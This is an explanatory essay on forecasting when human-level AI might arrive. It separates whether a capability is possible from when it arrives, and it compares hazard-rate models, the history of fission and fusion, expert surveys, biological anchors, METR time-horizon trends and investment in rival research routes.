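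With X = 300, a run of 64 failures had an 82% chance of happening even if AGI was possible, so the 20% probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 23%. Across the range he favoured, from X = 1,000 to X = 100, it rises to between 21% and 29%. Someone who had expected a 1 in 10 chance of success in the first year would have to raise it to 67%. The longer someone expected AGI to take, the less decades of failure should raise their probability that it is impossible.

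A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects to Davidson's model, saying it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on all the later ones. Davidson answers this kind of complaint by saying the model need not be literally true, as long as it produces a reasonable spread of dates. He also tried counting trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of by the calendar. When investment is growing quickly, this puts more trials into each year and raises the hazard. I.J. Good and others expected machines to match people within decades of 1956. A version of the model that counted only years would treat their computers and today's as equally likely to succeed.

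### Missing steps and rival routes

One way to estimate a hazard rate is to consider what is still missing. Suppose a capability needs one more discovery, which takes five years on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. The chance of making that discovery within t years is 1 − e^(−t/5), which is 86% for ten years.

Now suppose that it needs three such discoveries, and that researchers can't start on one until they have finished the one before. Ten years is enough for two on average, so they need better luck than usual to complete three:

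1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2) = 32%

If four separate routes could each lead to the capability, and each has three steps of its own and a 32% chance of success, the capability fails to arrive only if all four routes fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.32)⁴, or about 79%.

None of these cases has a barrier, and p is 1 in all of them. The ten-year chance is 86%, 32% or 79%, depending on the number of missing steps and the number of routes. Someone who knows only that nothing forbids the capability doesn't know how many steps are missing or how many routes there are.

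The 79% also assumes that the four routes have nothing to do with each other, which is rarely true. Different approaches to AI use the same chips and much of the same mathematics, and several may be waiting for the same idea. If the routes have their early steps in common and split only later, having four of them helps less:

| Steps that the four routes share | Chance that at least one succeeds within ten years |
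|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| The first | 66% |
| The first two | 52% |
| All three | 32% |

The routes may also draw on the same researchers. If a fixed number of researchers split equally among the four routes, and each route then moves at a quarter of the speed, every step takes 20 years on average. The chance that any route succeeds within ten years drops to about 6%. That is far lower than if everyone had worked on a single route, provided that route works.

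Dependence can also raise the chance. Perhaps nobody knows how difficult the field is, and it is equally likely that every step takes two years on average or that every step takes eight. The overall average is still five years, but the chance of finishing three steps in sequence within ten years rises from 32% to 50%, because if one step is easy, the others are too. The chance of finishing at least one of the four routes in that time falls from 79% to 72%, because if one route is slow, they all are.

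Davidson's own version of this model treats steps as independent, an assumption he calls "fairly unrealistic". Under this assumption, solving two problems easily doesn't make the next one more likely to be easy. This can make an estimate too high or too low, so a forecast that multiplies a long list of probabilities together should include an explanation of how the items are connected.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

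The *technological completion conjecture* is a careful version of the belief that whatever is possible will eventually happen. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical law and material constraints.

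The reasoning is that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments improve and general understanding grows, until a tiny effort is enough where a huge one was once needed. If so, funding one line of research instead of another changes when people get a capability but not whether they get it.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of further work to produce. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. The formula for G allows for the possibility that a technology never arrives. If the hazard is 10% this year and halves every year as people lose interest, the total chance of arrival never exceeds about 19%.

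But suppose the conjecture is true, so that G(t) approaches 1 as t increases without limit. This holds for a yearly hazard of 10% and also for one of 0.001%, but the average wait is ten years in the first case and 100,000 years in the second. The conjecture gives no date because a date depends on how fast G(t) rises, and the conjecture is only about its limit.

The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller. We may have no idea where she will be an hour after setting out, yet be confident that she will have reached her destination after five hours. Similarly, confidence that human-level AI will exist one day may well be justified, but it doesn't support a forecast for 2035.

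### Fission and fusion

Physicists in the 20th century knew of nothing that ruled out getting energy from nuclear fission or fusion. The first controlled fission chain reaction came in 1942, nine years after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Fusion power plants still don't exist, more than 50 years after they were forecast to arrive.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in England that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking "moonshine" (quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). Newspapers shortened the statement. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a 56-word report in New Zealand's Evening Star, left out the condition and said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

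Rutherford had in mind his colleagues' method of firing protons at lithium. Each nucleus they split gave off about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters used roughly six million times as much energy as they got back. Ernest Lawrence in California replied that it was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Rutherford was right about this route, as nobody ever built a power station by improving the protons' aim.

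The route that worked used neutrons, which have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau identified the missing step when he said that if someone found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Nobody knew whether such a reaction existed, and in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

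In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. When the news reached America early in 1939, Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", meaning 10%, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. By April teams in Paris and New York had measured between two and four new neutrons from each split, enough to sustain a chain reaction if few of them were lost. Fermi's team started one under a football stadium in Chicago on 2 December 1942, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *10 Intriguing Facts About the World's First Nuclear Chain Reaction* (2017). The builders of the atomic bomb then followed two routes at once, separating a rare form of uranium and making plutonium in reactors, and both worked.

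Fusion, in which light nuclei join, looked at least as promising. The Sun runs on it, and by 1952 the United States had used it in a bomb. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He told the delegates that nothing known in basic science showed controlled fusion to be impossible, and that less than 15 years had passed since Fermi's reactor. He predicted that people would find a method within two decades. Bhabha was inferring a date from the absence of a known barrier, and fission was his reason for thinking the date would be close. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reports that he expected useful electricity by 1975 and said he was being conservative.

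TIME's *Monster Conference* reported that nearly all the scientists at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, agreed that practical fusion power was many years off. *Progress in Fusion*, in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), complained that people had been enthusiastic without appreciating how difficult the problem was. The IAEA later said that Bhabha's forecast had come true "in some sense", because within 20 years physicists could hold a plasma (a gas so hot that electrons separate from its atoms) at a thousand electronvolts, or about 12 million degrees. This was real progress, but Bhabha's forecast was about power, and a power station needs a temperature roughly ten times higher.

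As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) says that only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, has ever got more energy out of a fusion reaction than went into the fuel. In December 2022, it used about 2 megajoules of laser light to release about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers drew some 300 megajoules from the grid.

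Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which hopes its machine SPARC will be next. SPARC is due to show a net gain in 2027, and a 400-megawatt plant called ARC is meant to supply power in the first half of the 2030s, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*. A rival, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with power by 2028. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) casts doubt on such promises.

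The difference has a physical cause. Neutrons carry no charge, so they can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, and each split supplies the neutrons for the next. Light nuclei repel each other, so fusion needs enormous heat, and the fuel has to stay hot and dense long enough to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. Fission mainly required the discovery of one fact about uranium, while fusion needed a long series of improvements to magnets, lasers and materials. Bhabha knew about the repulsion, but he could know that fusion was hard without knowing how many steps it would take.

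The dates alone can't establish that fission had a high hazard rate and fusion a low one. If both had had a 2% chance of success every year, there would have been a 17% chance of getting fission within nine years of 1933, and a 24% chance of still having no fusion power 71 years after Bhabha's speech. Neither outcome would have been very surprising. Fission and fusion are also two of the most famous cases in the history of technology, and people remember them because the forecasts were so wrong. They give an idea of how widely waiting times vary, but a typical case may look like neither.

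The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky judged the prospects of atomic energy better than the physicists did. In 1922 he wrote that people would inevitably gain control of it, and that this might happen soon or after a century. He was very confident about p and admitted that he knew almost nothing about G.

### When no route is known

It is also a mistake to think that a capability must be a long way off because nobody knows how to reach it. Leo Szilard made this mistake with the nuclear chain reaction. He had thought of the idea by 1934 and patented it, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He spent years looking for an element that would work, and ruled out beryllium and indium. In December 1938 he wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann discovered uranium fission that same month. When Szilard heard about it a few weeks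 later, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

The absence of a known route is also evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to barriers. Its strength depends on how early a route usually becomes visible. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that something will arrive within a year. For a power station, outsiders might see a route 90% of the time when arrival is that close and 20% of the time when it isn't. If they see none, the chance falls to about 1%. For a mathematical proof, they might see a route 30% of the time when arrival is close and 20% of the time when it isn't. Seeing none then lowers the chance only to about 9%.

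In 1958 it was sensible to say that fusion power would not arrive the next year, because fusion needs large machines that take years to build. The same reasoning failed for the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026, since a proof can be published without warning.

A long history of failure is also a poor guide to the remaining wait. One rule of thumb is that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Davidson distrusts this rule, giving the example that nobody expects a month-old building to come down in another month. The rule's estimate is too short in that case, but it can also be far too long. Early in 2026, the rule would have predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2190s.

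Hidden steps make past failure even less informative. The capability that needs three discoveries of five years each has about a 0.1% chance of arriving in the first year. If it still hasn't arrived after nine years, its chance of arriving in the tenth is more than 7%, because researchers have probably finished one or two of the steps by then. Someone who watched only for the finished capability would have seen no sign of this progress and might conclude that there was none.

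Evidence about the steps themselves is more useful. Davidson notes that where people can measure progress towards a goal, such as the number of transistors on a chip, they can extrapolate the trend instead of using a model as crude as his. He adds that some projects, such as a large settlement on Mars, have precursors that nobody could miss. AI's precursors are only partly visible. The data centres that train the largest models take years to build and anyone can photograph them, but a new training method can stay inside one company until the product comes out, as the one behind OpenAI's o1 did.

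## How forecasts treat the route

Forecasters often give a date for human-level AI without saying how they expect people to reach it. Some ask experts for a year and mention no route. Others estimate when one particular route will become affordable, or assume the current route will keep improving and extrapolate its trend. Published medians range from 2031 to after 3000, partly because forecasters have different targets and partly because they make different assumptions about the route.

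### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will outperform humans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. About 15% of those invited took part.

Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, such as the next 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve passes 50% in 2047. For "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, it passes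 50% in 2116.

The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain it by saying that full automation also requires deployment, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. The question about tasks was the only one that told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Only the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, including one that asked which job would be among the last to be automated.

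The answers also depended on how the question was asked. People asked to name years put a 50% chance of machine intelligence 17 years away, while people asked for the chances within fixed periods put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting curves to the answers and averaging them takes judgement.

Nobody asked these respondents for a route, and the analysis cannot properly represent an answer of "never". Grace and colleagues entered that answer as 100,000,000 years. They also used the gamma distribution, a curve that always reaches 100% eventually, so the analysis can represent a respondent who sees a 20% chance that the target is unreachable only as someone who expects a very long wait.

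AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. About 10% of those invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies, who know most about how the present route is going, are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

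### A panel that separates "whether" from "when"

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

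The panel answered two questions. One was whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, to which the median expert gave 80%. The other was when, assuming that they do agree by then. Here the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports tend to quote the second answer alone, which leaves out the chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the experts' medians together gives a rough idea of the difference:

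| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI is impossible, that it arrives in the 22nd century, or that it arrives but the panel can't agree that it has.

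### Counting years of effort

Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) uses a model that counts the years in which attempts to build AGI have failed, and it deliberately leaves out evidence about particular routes. Its central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other reasonable assumptions. For 2100, it gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

The panel's 80% for the same date is four times Davidson's figure. The definitions differ, and the panel answered five years later, but most of the gap presumably comes from what its members have seen AI do. Davidson's figure is a useful starting point for someone who thinks recent progress is irrelevant to human-level AI. For anyone else it needs a large adjustment, whose size depends on how promising they think the route is.

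### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, chose a route and estimated when people could afford it. The route was to train a very large neural network with roughly the methods of the time. Her target was "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation in her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, has three steps:

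1. Estimate how much computing the brain does. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that a transformative network would need about ten times as much to run.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a network.
3. Estimate when a developer could pay for that, as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow.

Step 2 is the hard one, and it relies on estimates from biology. In 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does 10²⁴ operations. The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person, so training it might take about that many. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor uses Cotra's estimate that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹ operations. Of the four anchors in between, three are based on how much data neural networks of different sizes need, and one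 on the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% to evolution and 75% to the four in between, and kept 10% for the chance that none was enough. Her median date was 2052.

A simplified version shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that developers could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020, and that chips, algorithms and budgets together multiply this by ten every three years, or every two:

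| Operations needed | Tenfold every three years | Tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (one lifetime) | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10³⁴ (an intermediate value) | 2050 | 2040 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2071 | 2054 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the system that succeeds will not use computation the way a brain does, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much the system will need. He also argued that people would find better AI methods before 2052, and that nobody can know in advance how much computation an undiscovered method requires.

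Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the framework mainly for putting bounds on the date, not for picking out a year. This answers Yudkowsky's objection for the latest date. If Cotra's route works, people will be able to build transformative AI once they can pay for it, and a better route can only make the date earlier. But the objection seriously weakens any claim about the earliest date, because a cheaper method could turn up at any time.

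Later events partly support both of them. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20 times the simple lifetime figure, and GPT-4 was not transformative, so the lowest anchor was too low for the methods of the day. But Cotra moved her median to 2040 only two years after the report, and developers have since added training for step-by-step reasoning, which her calculation did not estimate separately.

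Astral Codex Ten published readers' comments on a retrospective about the report, under the heading "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." One reader used to suspect that forecasters choose early dates because they hope to live to see AGI, but now thinks the bias was toward later dates.

Forecasters can estimate dates for other routes in the same way. Grace and colleagues list a model of whole brain emulation, whose median is 2064, and a model based on how often researchers have important insights, whose median is after the year 3000.

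### Extending the trend in task length

METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
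|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is about threefold growth a year. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, it has doubled about every three and a half months among models released since 2024, which is about tenfold growth a year. At a stricter standard of 80% success, METR measured a horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026.

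Extending the line gives a date for any task length, but not a precise one. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and left little to measure it against. The number of months from February 2026 until models can do a month of work (about 167 hours) is therefore anywhere from 5 to 35:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
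|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 35 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 27 months | 13 months |
| 66 hours | 9 months | 5 months |

Which of the two doubling times to use depends on the route. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models such as o1. These models added to the route in a way that nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

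*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement training takes up a sizeable share of computing. This is plausible because such training becomes harder to scale up as its share grows. If it uses 1% of a developer's computing, a 50-fold increase raises the total by only about half. Once it uses half of the total, the same increase requires about 25 times as much computing overall.

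METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, unlike much of what people do at work, so a long horizon on them may not carry over to real work. METR reports in one of its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular automated test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's staff could delegate at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not released the same detail.

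### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, adds a feedback loop to the trend. If AI can do most of the programming at an AI company, the company should improve its models faster, and the better models should speed up the work again. The first milestone in the project's model is therefore an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project used METR's time horizons to estimate how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would take.

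*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again and somewhat more confidence in the modelling. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the model, which predicts that AI will be doing 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

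Evidence for the loop is now appearing. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded in November 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. He also lists ways the extrapolation could fail, including bottlenecks that nobody has hit yet. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that matters most for the date.

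### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, records how well the company's models predict text before any further training. It uses *log-perplexity*, or loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens (e^0.91).

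The loss began to fall much faster in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how the loss was measured, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

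Even if the curve is right, it is hard to turn it into a date for a capability. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours because developers improved what they did after pretraining. Anyone who tracked only the loss would have thought the route had stalled.

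Forecasters also can't tell from a given loss which abilities a model will have. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, but it says nobody could have predicted that this would happen at that loss. It expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

### If the route stalls or changes

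Suppose that language models stop improving in 2028, or that a very different kind of system overtakes them. The forecasts would go wrong in different ways:

| Method | If language models stall | If another route overtakes them |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and panels | The old dates stand until someone asks again, and nobody can tell how far they relied on language models | The same |
| Davidson's years of effort | Each further year without AGI lowers the chance slightly, whatever the reason | The model can't register the new route before it succeeds |
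| Biological anchors | The latest date fails, unless some other method can make use of the same computing | The date is too late if the new route is cheaper |
| METR's time horizon | The extrapolated line goes on rising until new models fall clearly below it | The tests may miss a system whose strengths lie outside software |
| AI Futures Project | The feedback loop never gets going, and the dates are much too early | The loop could still matter, if AI coders helped to find the new route |
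| Pretraining loss | A flat curve could mean a stall, but it was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 while abilities grew | A system that doesn't predict text has no comparable loss |

METR's trend would give the quickest warning, since companies release new models every few months. Surveys are the slowest, and the latest one from AI Impacts was almost two years old when it was published. But they are the only forecasts here that already include the opinions of people who expect the present route to fail.

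### Did forecasters doubt the route or misjudge its speed?

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd scored himself as well:

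| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

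In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement training, longer thinking, and software that lets models act as agents. So far they have, and his errors were mostly about speed rather than the route. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%.

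In mathematics, by contrast, Todd doubted how far the route could go. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Others had similar doubts. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

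Most of the other forecasters gave only a number, so it's impossible to tell which mistake they made. Suppose one forecaster gives models a 50% chance of stalling at 40% on a test and a 50% chance of reaching 94%. Another is sure that models will keep improving, but slowly, and will reach 67%. The average forecast is 67% in both cases. If the result is 94%, the first should conclude that the models didn't stall and needn't change much else, while the second has to rethink how fast models improve.

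Todd's results also don't show whether the current route leads to AGI. The researchers who told the AAAI that scaling was unlikely to produce general intelligence could still have expected high scores in mathematics. Most of the measures on which forecasters underestimated progress are tests with clear answers, but Naam finds that people who extended the trends to everyday work expected too much. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

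He found *AI 2027* to be one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers had thought it extreme. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. This is evidence for a model that assumes the route keeps working, but it comes from a period when that assumption held.

### Reporting "never", the route and the date

A forecaster could make these assumptions visible by publishing three things: the chance that the target is never reached, the chance that each route gets there first, and a range of dates for each route if it does. Let q₁ be the chance that route 1 is the first to succeed, and G₁(t) the chance that it has done so within t years if it is. Then

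P(arrival within t years) = q₁G₁(t) + q₂G₂(t) + q₃G₃(t) + ...

This is p × G(t) with a separate term for each route, and the q's add up to p. Here is an invented forecast for human-level AI:

| Outcome | Chance | By 2035, if this route is first | By 2050, if this route is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present route gets there first | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| A new kind of AI gets there first | 30% | 20% | 60% |
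| Brain emulation gets there first | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Nobody ever gets there | 10% | – | – |

The overall chance by 2035 is 0.55 × 60% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 39%, and by 2050 it is 69%. The median is therefore around 2040, and most forecasters would have published only that year.

Suppose researchers show that the present route can't reach the target. If the forecaster learns nothing else, they can cross out the first row and scale up the rest until they add to 100%. A new kind of AI rises to 67%, brain emulation to 11% and "never" to 22%. The chance by 2035 falls from 39% to 14%, and the chance by 2050 from 69% to 42%. A reader who knew only the median of 2040 could not have calculated these changes. In practice the dates for the other routes would change too, because researchers might move to them and speed them up, or investors might lose interest in AI altogether.

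The same table shows where two forecasters disagree. One may give the present route a 90% chance of working but expect it to take until 2045, while another gives it a 30% chance but expects success by 2030 if it works at all. A stall would surprise the first forecaster much more than the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute already separates "whether" from "when", and in the same poll it asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as how the dates would change with the level of investment. Grace and colleagues could add a question about the route to their next survey with fairly little effort. Nobody can currently combine their dates with the AAAI's answers about scaling, because different people answered the two surveys.

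Forecasters who describe one route in detail also have to consider the routes they left out. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* breaks the path to AGI into steps, such as low enough running costs and a huge expansion of chip production, and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4%. Ten steps with a 60% chance each would come to about 0.6%, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. The paper's forecasters say they estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, which handles the dependence between steps. But a reader also asked about alternative routes, which are harder to account for. If another route needs far fewer chips, AGI could still arrive without the expansion in chip production, and the chance of reaching it that way has to be added separately.

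## What the distinction changes in funding, safety research and law

Investors, safety researchers and legislators have to act before anyone knows which forecast is right, but they don't all need the same information. An investor who backs a laboratory is betting that its route will work, and usually that it will work by a certain date. A legislator who wants to ban a capability doesn't need to know the route or the date, but has to define the capability precisely enough for a court to apply the ban.

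### Money for rival routes

Some investors are betting that language models won't be enough. Yann LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion in March to build world models, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which wants its agents to learn by trial and error in simulated environments. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one. Odyssey, which also develops world models, raised $310 million, according to Dotson's *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026).

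| Laboratory | Route | Raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Intuition | World models | $134 million | October 2025 |
| World Labs | World models of 3D spaces | $1 billion | February 2026 |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1 billion | March 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement training instead of human text | $1.1 billion | April 2026 |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | June 2026 |

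Such bets make up a large share of AI funding in Europe. Based on figures in Tech.eu's *European AI startup funding raised during H1 2026* (2026), AMI and Ineffable took about 30% of the €6.0 billion that European AI companies raised in the first half of the year. But all five rounds in the table total only about $3.5 billion, while Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) reports $240 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the first part of 2026 alone, nearly 70 times as much.

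Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* gives a broader total of $15 billion for new laboratories pursuing general intelligence, compared with nearly $400 billion for the leading ones. Radical Ventures invests in World Labs. Its $15 billion figure overstates investment in alternatives to language models, because some of the new laboratories build language models too. The firm also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back a new team. The two companies show that a new team can reach the front of the field, but they got there by scaling language models, so their success is little evidence that a world model will work.

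The date also matters to investors. Someone who wants a return of 15% a year needs a payoff four times as large if it comes after 20 years instead of ten. Transformer points out that language models may reach AGI before any alternative is ready, so even a better route could come too late to be profitable. A venture fund might therefore turn down a route that it expects to succeed in 2046, while a government or a charity that can wait might sensibly fund it.

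### Did language models delay AGI?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC test of unfamiliar puzzles, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and the hype about language models had drawn in money and people that could have gone to other routes. He also said that progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

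Earlier in the interview, Patel had told Chollet about friends who expected AGI within a few years. They agreed that scaling was not enough, but thought it made the remaining steps fairly easy. In their view, a model that had learned so much from text would mainly need reinforcement training that rewarded reasoning when it led to correct answers, and developers would add that within a couple of years. Chollet thought these remaining steps were the hard part.

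OpenAI released o1 three months later. In December 2024 its next reasoning model, o3, scored 87.5% on Chollet's test, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, in a setting that used 172 times the usual amount of computing. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

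Patel's friends were right about what developers would add, but that doesn't settle whether there was a delay. Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced if the money had gone to more routes, so we can't measure one. Chollet's preferred route was a search through possible programs, guided by a neural network. He expected the best solution to use parts of language models, so even on his view some of the work on them was not wasted.

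His complaint about secrecy is easier to check. DeepSeek published a training method comparable to o1's about four months after o1 came out, so in that case secrecy delayed outsiders by months rather than years.

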